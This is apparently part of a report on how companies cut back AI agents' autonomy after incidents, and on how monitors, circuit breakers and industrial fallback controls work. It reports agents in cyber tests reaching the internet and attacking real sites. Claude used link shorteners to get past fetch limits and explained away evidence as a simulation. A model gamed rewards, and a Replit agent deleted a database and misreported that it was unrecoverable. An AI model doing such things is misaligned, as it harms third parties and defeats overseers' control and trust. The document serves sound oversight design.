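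The pause gave Anthropic time to change how it ran the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the main addition, a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. If so, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending one run out of thousands is a much smaller reduction than stopping every evaluation, and the classifier can act before anyone reads the alert. A similar classifier working at OpenAI could have acted during the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test.

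A monitor also has to recognise the behaviour. Anthropic later ran its monitors on records of the incidents and found that the new blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the PyPI incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led those monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A monitor that looks for an unexpected internet connection is presumably harder to mislead in this way than one that judges whether the model's explanation makes sense.

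Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and needed a modified classifier for them. If a classifier ends a task whenever it detects a forbidden action, a model in training may learn to avoid the classifier rather than the action. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review or a newer version of the classifier. Internal and external cyber evaluations were running again. By default, outside testers now had to run them without internet access, tell the model what was off limits and monitor it continuously. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and slowing some releases, but not stopping.

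Anthropic had already used two other kinds of reduction that year. In February, it noticed that a model in training had started gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint made before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the environments that had taught it. Unlike OpenAI's rebuilt server, this rollback dealt with what the model had learned. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after they were fixed.

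The broadest cut in an AI system's scope or autonomy came in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes further cases in which Claude acted improperly on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

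*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) describes the cut as covering all evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. In the link-shortening case, Claude used an ordinary web service to get around the fetch tool's existing limits, which helps explain why the company chose such a broad measure. However, the cut would not affect employees' everyday use of Claude, where some of the cases arose, and it makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic had raised the problem of realism in July, when it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

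One other tester that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), caught its agents while they were still acting. It noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation on July 28. In 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it knew which connection to close, whereas OpenAI had to work out how its agents were getting online.

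### Smaller reductions in products

Companies have also cut back AI systems that customers or employees were already using. An early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023 and soon produced hostile and bizarre replies in long conversations. Microsoft said on its Bing blog that very long sessions could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its answer as a turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. The cap prevented the long conversations in which the model failed, so Microsoft did not have to repair the model first. Most people lost little, since Microsoft reported that the vast majority found their answers within five turns. A few days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day.

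In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but as with Summer Yue's inbox, nothing outside the model enforced the instruction. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on X that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change the code. Separating the databases protects every customer, including those who forget to switch modes. The planning mode gives users a way to enforce a freeze like the one Lemkin had asked for.

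Amazon kept its AI coding tools available but limited what some engineers could do with them without approval. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company's retail business had suffered a series of outages and would start requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had to do with the outages. The rule resembles approval mode, except that the reviewer sees a finished change rather than each step the AI took.

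### How the cases compare

The delay in the table below runs from the first known harmful act (for Bing, from the product's launch) until the company noticed the problem.

| Case | Trigger | Delay before detection | Removed | Left on | Time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 5 | Server outage | About 40 days after the first unintended internet access; some staff knew earlier | Shared credential, known weak points | The rebuilt server; cyber tests, after a short pause | Not contained: agents were online again 47 hours after the rebuild |
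| OpenAI, July 19 | Security alert | 11½ days after agents got back online | The test, accounts, network access, the package server, then the model | Customer products | 5½ hours to the first stop; ten days to the last model copy |
| Anthropic, July 23 | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest incident found at first | Cyber evaluations, higher-risk training | Released models, lower-risk training | Same day, but the harmful runs had finished |
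| Microsoft, 2023 | Public reports of strange replies | Days | Long conversations | Search and short chats | Ten days from launch |
| Replit, 2025 | A customer's complaint | Short, as the customer noticed it himself | The agent's access to live databases during development | The coding agent | Days, for the first changes |
| Amazon, 2026 | A series of outages | Varied by outage | Engineers' right to release AI-assisted changes without senior approval | The coding tools | No single incident to contain |

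In the two most serious cases, the companies took far longer to notice the problem than to act on it. If the shop's refund agent were losing money at its worst-case rate of $24,000 an hour, a fault that went unnoticed for 11½ days would cost about $6.6 million. A delay of five and a half hours between the alert and the first cut would add about $130,000. Noticing the fault a day earlier would save the shop much more than making the first cut immediately after the alert.

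The cases that customers noticed ended sooner, partly because failures like a rude chatbot or an empty database are easy to see. When the agents in the cyber tests got online, nobody at the companies was monitoring them in real time, and the organisations they attacked often didn't notice either.

### Relying on the companies' own accounts

Almost everything known about these reductions comes from the companies that made them. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' runs and took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days at its offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They checked what the agents did between July 8 and 13, but their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, so they did not check whether OpenAI removed 22 accounts or shut down the model on the dates it gives. They did not see OpenAI's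 report before it came out.

For the first five weeks, the public had even less information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the disclosure, and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The report OpenAI eventually published includes unflattering details, such as the June 27 decision to let the test continue, that a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out.

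Early accounts can also be wrong without any intention to mislead. In July, Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. By September it had concluded instead that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about the possible harm. The explanation affects which reduction in scope or autonomy is appropriate. If the only fault was an open connection, closing it would be enough, but a model that explains away warning signs may do the same in other settings. Anthropic has since given METR broad access to its records and staff so that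 METR can conduct its own investigation.

Some of the companies' most encouraging claims are hypothetical. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the alert worked but the staff on call let the test continue.

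The published cases are also a biased sample. A company has little reason to announce a small reduction that worked, and it cannot announce an incident it has not found. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Nobody can therefore calculate from these cases how often narrow reductions succeed.

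## When should autonomy be reduced, and can software decide?

When an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27, they had a plausible explanation for it and no sign yet of serious harm, so they let the test continue. That was a mistake, but a company that stopped work at every alert would get little done. Operators have to weigh what a reduction might save against what it will cost. The basic rule is to reduce a system's scope or autonomy when

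probability of a real fault × loss avoided > cost of the reduction

The probability is often lower than people expect, even after a good alarm has gone off.

### An alarm at the shop

Suppose a typical fault makes the refund agent approve 120 claims an hour that it should refuse. This loses the shop $4,800 an hour, a fifth of the worst case. Faults occur in 1 hour in 500. The shop has an alarm that goes off in 90% of the hours with a fault, but also in 2% of the hours without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

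P(fault | alarm) = (0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0827

or about 8%. The alarm is fairly accurate, but healthy hours are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. In 500 hours it will go off about 11 times, and on average only one of those alarms will be real.

In approval mode, the shop would pay twenty people $30 an hour each, or $600 an hour in total, to spend two minutes on each claim. If they caught every wrong refund, the expected saving would be 8.27% of $4,800, or $397, so one alarm doesn't justify the cost. A loose cap on refunds would halve the loss and cost only $100 an hour in delayed payments. The shop should impose the cap because its expected saving is $199.

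The table shows the expected cost of the next hour under each option, counting both the restriction and the wrong refunds that still get through.

| Chance of a fault | Do nothing | Refund cap | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $96 | $148 | $600 |
| 8.3% (after one alarm) | $397 | $299 | $600 |
| 30% | $1,440 | $820 | $600 |
| 80% | $3,840 | $2,020 | $600 |

The cap is cheapest when the chance of a fault is between about 4% and 21%, and approval mode is cheapest above that. A second alarm from an independent monitor with the same error rates would raise the chance of a fault to about 80%. But monitors that read the same data tend to make the same errors. For example, a rush of returns after Christmas might falsely set off both.

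Approval mode also costs more than $600 if the shop doesn't have twenty reviewers available. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load in advance. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Fewer false alarms would help the shop more than better detection. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating monitors on AI-controlled robots, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate, above which stopping the robot at every alarm costs more than never stopping it. This rate is the expected saving from ending failed attempts early, divided by the extra cost of interrupting a good one. For the shop, using approval mode after every alarm would cover its cost if the false-alarm rate fell from 2% of healthy hours to below about 1.3%. If the alarm instead caught every fault but the false-alarm rate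 stayed at 2%, the chance that an alarm signaled a real fault would rise only to 9.1%, below the 12.5% at which approval mode covers its cost.

Before it restricts anything, the shop can also have one person check 20 recently approved refunds, which would take 40 minutes and cost $20. During a fault, at least a fifth of the approvals are wrong, so the chance that all 20 are good is only about 1%. Finding no bad refunds would therefore nearly rule out a fault of this size, and finding several would nearly confirm one.

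These figures cover one hour. If a fault would otherwise run unnoticed for three hours, the expected loss after an alarm is about $1,190. An hour of approval mode would then be worth its $600 cost if that was long enough to find and stop the fault, though checking a sample first would still be cheaper.

### When the harm is irreversible

If the shop could recover three quarters of its wrong refunds by charging customers' cards, a fault would cost only $1,200 an hour. After one alarm, the cap would then save an expected $50, which is less than it costs, so the shop should check a sample instead.

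Suppose instead that the fault makes the agent email customers' personal details to strangers. The shop can't undo this and estimates the harm at $100,000 an hour. With the same odds as before, the expected loss after one alarm is about $8,300 an hour, so it is worth paying $600 an hour to have people approve the emails. Approval mode is now worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above 0.6%, down from 12.5%. If the harm were above $300,000 an hour, approval mode would be worth its cost even without an alarm, because a 1-in-500 chance of losing $300,000 is an expected loss of $600. The shop should then make approval permanent instead of waiting for an emergency.

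Irreversible harm also makes waiting riskier. The shop can leave approval mode if better evidence shows it was unnecessary, but it can't retrieve leaked data. Expected values can understate the problem. If a loss of $100,000 would bankrupt the shop, an 8% chance of it is much worse than a certain loss of $8,000, even though the expected loss is the same.

The probability is also hardest to estimate for rare, serious failures, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes may require more observations than a deployment can plausibly accumulate. Even at 1 hour in 500, the shop would need about seven months of continuous operation to see ten faults. It would have to guess the probability of a fault a hundred times rarer. Acting on a pessimistic guess would be prudent when the harm is permanent and the restriction causes little disruption.

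### What happens after the alarm

The calculation so far assumes that a restriction stops bad refunds without spoiling good ones. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that interventions can have worse results. The researchers trained a small model to predict when an agent was going to fail, and it scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

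On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions made little difference to an agent running on the GLM-4.7 model. For an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, even the least harmful version reduced the success rate from 64% to 38.5%, although the interventions relied on the same accurate predictor.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with two rates. The recovery rate *r* is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful runs that it ruins. If a share *p* of runs would fail without it, the intervention raises the success rate only when

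p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the intervention turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and about 56% of successful runs into failures. It would therefore help only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. The actual failure rate was about 89%, and in the full test the best version raised success by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers recommend running a 50-task pilot like this before turning on automatic intervention.

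Their interventions corrected an agent in the middle of a task without changing its permissions, so the rates don't apply directly to scope reduction. But the shop could run the same kind of pilot by putting a sample of claims through approval mode on an ordinary day and counting how many honest claims the reviewers refuse or delay.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfect alarm for restarting an agent produces no extra successes if a fresh attempt has no chance of succeeding within the remaining budget. The alarm still saves money by ending doomed runs early. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers rules for deciding when to intervene, with statistical guarantees on false interventions and on detection. The guarantees don't cover the result of an intervention, which depends on the action the operators choose.

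### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically cuts off a function when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three states. While the breaker is closed, requests go through, as current does in an electrical circuit. If too many fail, the breaker opens and blocks further requests. After a cooldown, it becomes half-open and lets one test request through. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes and the software increases traffic gradually to avoid overwhelming the newly recovered tool. If the test fails, the breaker opens again. The cooldown prevents flapping, which is repeated switching on and off.

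Breakers typically have simple settings. *HiveMind* (2026), which schedules requests from many agents at once, opens the breaker when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed and tries again after 10 seconds. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives as examples a 50% error rate within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, with a test every 30 seconds. It also advises telling users when a fallback gives them worse service.

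These settings suit a tool that has stopped working, because a broken tool usually returns errors that software can count. A wrong refund produces no error, since the payment goes through normally. The shop needs to measure something the fault changes, such as the share of claims the agent approves. Suppose a healthy agent approves 70% of claims and a faulty one 90%, and the breaker opens at 80%. If the breaker looks at the last 20 claims, which is two minutes' work, a healthy agent will reach 80% by chance in about a quarter of windows. With a window of 200 claims, this happens about once in a thousand. But 200 claims take 20 minutes, and a fault loses $1,600 in that time. A real shop's normal approval rate would also vary with the season and product mix, which would cause more false alarms.

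The breaker needs a stricter threshold for restoring the agent's permission to issue refunds than for removing it. If it opened and closed at 80%, an agent hovering near 80% would repeatedly lose and regain permission. The shop could open the breaker at 80% and close it only after the rate had stayed below 74% for several windows. Industrial controllers use similar rules to avoid rapid switching. The shop can keep measuring the rate in approval mode because the agent still proposes refunds.

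A single test request isn't enough for the refund agent either, though one success is good evidence that a broken tool is working again. If a fifth of the agent's approvals are wrong, it will pass a one-claim test about 80% of the time, but it will get 20 approvals right in a row only about 1% of the time.

Fixed rules can be very precise within a narrow range. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a fixed check on tool use raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. When it detected a fault, it nearly always did so within one step of the fault appearing. But it caught only 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of runs stuck in a loop, and it missed every other kind of fault the researchers introduced. A separate circuit breaker for loops ended stuck runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

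A language model can look for a wider range of problems, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that such monitors have the same reliability limits as the agents they supervise. An agent's own reports are an even weaker basis for a breaker. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 58% of the to-do items agents marked complete after editing code had no test or other verification between the edit and the claim. A breaker that relied on agents to report their own failures would probably miss many of them.

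### Automatic demotion

A circuit breaker can lower an agent's autonomy instead of switching a function off completely. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give each of an agent's skills its own autonomy level, from only observing, to drafting work that people must approve, to working alone. The software demotes a skill when people correct too large a share of its output, or when its inputs become too unfamiliar. It measures the correction rate over many outputs so that an occasional error doesn't change the skill's level. Promotion requires a low and falling correction rate and a person's authorisation. Under this design, the shop's agent could lose the right to judge damaged-goods claims alone while it continued to handle missing parcels.

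Weber and Taneja acknowledge a weakness in this measurement. Corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop reading carefully, so they recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice. Their small pilot tested whether switching techniques could restore the quality of an agent's answers, but it didn't test the demotion rule.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, lets any team member demote an AI system without formal approval. A critical error or two consecutive work cycles with too many errors leads to immediate demotion. A system also loses autonomy when the team no longer has the capacity to check its work, even if the system has done nothing wrong. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) likewise requires a person to authorise each promotion but allows autonomy to be reduced without authorisation.

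Making an agent easy to demote and hard to promote is sensible when a false alarm costs much less than a missed fault, but it prolongs the effect of each false alarm. The shop's alarm would give three or four false alarms a week. If the agent dropped into approval mode each time and waited eight hours for a manager to restore its autonomy, the false alarms alone would cost about $16,000 a week. Automatic demotion therefore needs either a precise alarm or a person who can review demotions quickly.

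The system described in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) limits this drawback by demoting agents only for the kind of work that is going wrong. It runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where agents diagnose and repair network faults at one of five trust levels. If their failure rate for one category of incident crosses a threshold within a time window, they drop to a lower level for that category. If failures spike across all categories, the entire system can fall back to advisory mode, in which agents suggest repairs and engineers carry them out. This fallback suits failures with a common cause, such as a bad model update, which could affect every category before any one of them had enough cases to cross its own threshold.

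The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help. They made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. These are good results for the system overall, but they provide little evidence about the demotion rule, because Malik doesn't report how often the breakers demoted an agent or how often those demotions were right.

Software can also reduce an agent's autonomy before anything goes wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, links an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. A severe disruption would make those tests irrelevant, so the software would lower the agent's trading limit or require approval for each trade. Every change of authority also gets a new version number. If an order received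 approval under version 41 and is still in a queue when version 42 begins, the software rejects it, whereas a simple breaker might let it through. So far Shajari has tested the design only with simulated trading.

### Tests of automatic containment

*AIR* is one of the few experiments in which software both detected and contained incidents. Its developers wrote rules that specify which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to repair it. For example, if a household agent pours coffee onto a television, it must switch the television off and clean up the liquid. The software then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

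The researchers tested three types of agent, all running on GPT-5: a code agent that writes and runs programs, an agent that does household tasks in a simulation, and an agent that uses a web browser. For each type, the software detected more than 90% of incidents. Where repair was possible, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the researchers considered repair impossible in 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. Those 18 categories accounted for nearly four fifths of the code agent's incidents.

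In those cases the software could only prevent a repeat, which it did well. When the researchers ran the same coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Each new rule in effect slightly and permanently reduces what the agent may do.

The biggest limitation is that the failing agent itself decides whether an incident has occurred and then carries out the repair. With written repair steps, the household agent succeeded 92% of the time and the browser agent 98%. Without them, those rates fell to 81% and 77%. The tests also gave the agents risky tasks, so there was no reason to think their judgement was faulty. At the shop, the software would rely on the refund agent to judge whether a refund it had just approved was a mistake.

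*AIR* raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. The checks made safe tasks take at least 40% longer. The developers wrote the main rules to match the known risks in each test set, so the results don't show how the software would handle an unexpected kind of fault.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework from the bank Barclays with four levels of containment:

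1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions.
2. It finishes its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals without review.
3. It loses some tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. It moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake responses.

At the fourth level, the refund agent would keep issuing refunds and receiving confirmations, but no money would move. The shop could then study the fault safely, though customers would still be waiting for their money.

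Wang and colleagues evaluated the framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs, and a language model scored the results. The framework detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts before they were complete. These figures could be quite different with real agents and tools.

The framework deliberately accepts some missed violations. If records of an agent's actions arrive too late to be sorted, the software processes them out of order. This can hide a violation but, according to the researchers, never creates a false one. They argue that stopping legitimate work by mistake often does more harm than occasionally missing a violation. Under the decision rule, this is true of approval mode at the shop after a single alarm, but not when the agent may be leaking personal data.

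The mix of test cases also makes alarms look better than they would in real use. About two thirds of the scenarios contained an attack, whereas the shop has a fault in one of every 500 hours. If two thirds of the shop's hours were faulty, about 99% of its mediocre alarm's warnings would be correct.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has adopted a rule that puts more weight on missed faults. Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors find something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't be certain within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the page.

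Under the rule, staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they act. This makes sense for cyber tests, where the harm can be severe and pausing a test mostly just delays it. The rule also limits how long an investigation can delay a decision. If the shop adopted it for refunds, two people could check the sample of 20 claims in 20 minutes, and most false alarms would not lead to a reduction.

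But the rule might not have stopped the test on June 27, because the responders may have thought that a known test was enough to explain the activity. Staff would need to ask both whether the monitor had made an error and whether the activity was safe.

### Starting narrow or starting broad

Operators can begin with a small restriction and tighten it if the problem continues, or begin with a large one and restore functions as they learn more. After one alarm, starting small is cheaper for the shop because the cap has an expected cost of $299 for the hour, compared with $600 for approval mode. While the cap is in place, the shop can check a sample of refunds and tighten the restriction if it finds bad ones.

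A narrow restriction works only if it covers the fault. If there is an even chance that the agent can pay customers by a route outside the cap, the cap's expected saving falls from $199 to $99, which is less than its $100 cost. OpenAI's July 6 repair of its package server failed because it didn't cover the fault. A broad restriction, such as the removal of that server later in the month, can stop a fault before anyone understands it.

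Starting with a broad restriction costs more when the alarm is false, and the cost depends on how soon someone restores the system. Approval mode costs the shop $600 if a manager can lift it within the hour, but $4,800 if it lasts all night, which is as much as the fault costs in an hour. Staff may also hesitate to use a control that stops everything, particularly if they have been wrong before.

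Software can combine the two approaches by applying broad restrictions for only a few seconds, then narrowing them. In Zhan and colleagues' Airlock system, the more selective method first holds everything that the bad data might be about to affect. It then looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that leaves no path from the affected agents to any protected action, counting only restrictions predicted to take effect before the harm occurs. Once every site has confirmed that its restrictions are in place, the software releases the unneeded holds. In the smart-home test with a late alarm, the first preventable bad command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, too soon for a person to choose between restrictions.

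The shop could do something similar, but more slowly. When the alarm goes off, software imposes the cap and, if customers' details may be at risk, also holds outgoing email. Staff then have 30 minutes to check 20 refunds and a few of the held emails. If everything is in order, they lift the restrictions. By then the cap has cost about $50 and the check about $20, and any held replies go out late. If staff find bad refunds or can't tell, they switch to approval mode.

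## How do industrial controllers fall back to simpler control?

A chemical plant can usually keep operating without its most sophisticated software because simpler controllers underneath are already running the equipment. Plant engineers choose this fallback when they design the plant, whereas staff at the refund shop have to find a substitute for the agent while it is paying bad claims. Engineers have also worked out how to switch controllers without disturbing the process, and how to calculate the last moment when it is safe to switch.

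### Layers of control

The lowest layer consists of feedback loops. Each loop measures one thing, such as the level in a tank, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve to close the gap. Most loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a formula based on how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An operator can switch a loop to manual and set the valve directly.

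*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes two layers above the control loops that choose their setpoints. The upper layer, an optimiser, calculates the most profitable operating point from prices and a model of the plant. The supervisory layer below it converts that operating point into setpoints and reassigns the loops' tasks when a valve or pump reaches its limit. A separate safety system shuts the process down if it nears dangerous conditions.

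| Layer | Its job | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Finds the most profitable targets | The targets stay where they are and the plant earns less |
| Supervisory control | Sets the loops' targets and deals with equipment at its limit | Operators must watch for limits and change the targets themselves |
| PID loops | Hold levels, pressures and temperatures steady | Operators must adjust the valves by hand |
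| Safety system | Shuts the process down near a dangerous limit | Nothing stops an accident if the other layers fail |

The plant can keep running without its optimiser because the loops need only a setpoint, which can be constant. Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually have no optimiser at all, and *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides, adds that manual control is still common. The fallback is therefore ordinary operation, which staff practise every day.

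The layers also run at different speeds, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each should be 4 to 10 times slower than the one below. At a ratio of four, a loop gets about 98% of the way to a new setpoint before the layer above can change it again. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to interfere with each other. A slow top layer is also easier to do without, because its last targets go out of date gradually.

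Losing the supervisory layer is more serious. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a tank that separates gas from oil, where a compressor holds the pressure at 70 bar. If too much gas arrives, the compressor reaches full speed and the pressure rises. At 71 bar, a second controller takes over and reduces the flow into the tank. Without the second controller, an operator would have to notice the rising pressure and cut the flow in time.

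The same paper has a good example of graceful degradation, in which a cow barn gives up its goals in a planned order. A fan removes carbon dioxide but also cools the barn. Ideally, carbon dioxide stays below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature stays between 5°C and 20°C. As the weather gets colder, the controls respond as follows:

1. The fan slows down to keep the barn at 5°C.
2. If carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 ppm, the fan holds it there and lets the temperature fall. At 4°C an expensive heater comes on.
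3. If the heater is at full power and the barn still cools to 0°C, the fan slows again and the air gets worse.
4. At 3,000 ppm, which would make the cows sick, the fan speeds up and the temperature drops below freezing.

This requires one simple controller for each limit and a few rules for choosing between their outputs. The designer had to decide in advance that it is better for the cows to be cold than sick. The refund shop could also decide before a failure whether it would rather answer customers late or pay some bad claims.

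### The independent safety system

Fairly old guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains why the safety system should be separate from the ordinary control system. A company may not claim that its ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years. If the only protection is an operator responding to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail one time in ten, which would mean an accident about every 114 years. With exceptional care over alarms and training, HSE assumes one failure in a hundred, or an accident about every 1,140 years.

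This multiplication, like combining the shop's two alarms, is valid only if the failures are independent. HSE therefore recommends measures such as separate wiring, separate power and different technology.

According to HSE, automatic shutdowns, which engineers call trips, should not normally reset themselves. Some must do more than cut the power. For example, a runaway chemical reaction may need emergency cooling, so the cooling water and its pumps count as part of the safety system.

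### Bumpless transfer

Suppose an operator has set a tank's inlet valve to 60% open by hand, while the disconnected PID controller calculates that it should be 35% open. If the operator simply switches the controller back on, the valve jumps to 35%, and the sudden change in flow disrupts the equipment downstream.

Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by making the new controller start from the old one's output. For a simple controller whose output is *Ke* + *b*, McMillan (2015), in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the rule

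b = m − Ke

Here *m* is the manual setting, *e* is the current error and *K* is how strongly the controller reacts to it. If the operator left the valve at 60%, the level is 5 cm below its setpoint and *K* is 2% per centimetre, the error contributes 10%. The controller therefore sets *b* to 50%, so that its first output matches the manual setting of 60%. It then gradually moves the valve to the position that removes the error.

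A PID controller adds up past errors, and while it is disconnected the total can keep growing even though the controller cannot correct them. Engineers call this windup. A long disconnection can therefore worsen the jump in the controller's output on reconnection, and the controller may command the valve to open fully. Skogestad recommends continuously feeding the controller the valve's actual position so that its output stays close to that position.

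Engineers disagree about what should happen to the setpoint. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer quoted by McMillan, sees it change to match the current measurement in 99% of cases, so nothing moves until someone chooses a new target. The alternative is to keep the old setpoint, which the controller starts working towards at once. Changing the setpoint is gentler, but if someone has left a tank too full, the controller will hold it at that level.

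*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) applies the same idea to replacing whole programs. The new program first runs on live data while the old one stays in charge. Once the new program's output has settled, the software switches the old one off and the new one on. The shop could test a replacement model this way by letting it judge live claims without paying them. In an emergency the shop would probably have to skip this test, but it could still avoid the equivalent of a bump by giving the replacement a list of open claims, promises and pending payments.

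### Mode shedding

A loop that takes its setpoint from another computer needs a way to detect that the computer has failed. A frozen setpoint looks like a steady one, so the loop could go on heating a tank for a batch that ended an hour ago. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* describes a common precaution, a "heartbeat" signal that shows the outside controller is still running.

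When a control loop loses its signal, it drops to a simpler mode, which engineers call mode shedding. It might switch from following the computer to following a setpoint from the operator, or to manual, where the operator controls the valve. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes an industrial measuring instrument with a built-in PID controller that sheds mode if the computer's setpoint is marked bad. The instrument also has a time limit for the computer to renew the setpoint. In Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, engineers can choose whether the output to the valve stays at its last value or moves to a preset one, and whether the change lasts until someone resets it.

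Holding the last value is sensible if only the signal has failed, but dangerous if the process is already moving toward an unsafe state. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a refinery heater whose temperature rose above its configured range during a busy start-up. The software treated the reading as unreliable and, because of a default setting that few engineers knew about, switched the loop to manual. That left enough fuel flowing to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the switch, and the heater nearly burned out.

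An AI agent's permissions could work similarly. The shop's payment system could let the agent issue refunds freely only while it receives a fresh signal from the monitor every minute. If the monitor crashed, the payment system would fall back to a low refund cap, even if nobody had noticed the crash. The cap is the preset value, and choosing it in advance avoids the heater's problem.

### The Simplex architecture

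Mode shedding deals with a controller that stops sending commands, but a controller that keeps sending bad ones is a harder problem. Sha and colleagues worked on it in the 1990s because factories refused to upgrade their software for fear of stopping production. The usual protection was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority. But if engineers upgraded one copy out of three, the other two would outvote it, and if they upgraded two and introduced a bug, the plant would fail.

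Simplex, a design by Sha and colleagues, pairs a complex controller that performs better but that nobody can prove safe with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor, also verified, lets the complex controller run the plant but switches to the simple one while it can still recover. In a demonstration with software that balanced an upright pendulum, the researchers invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked. According to the researchers, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

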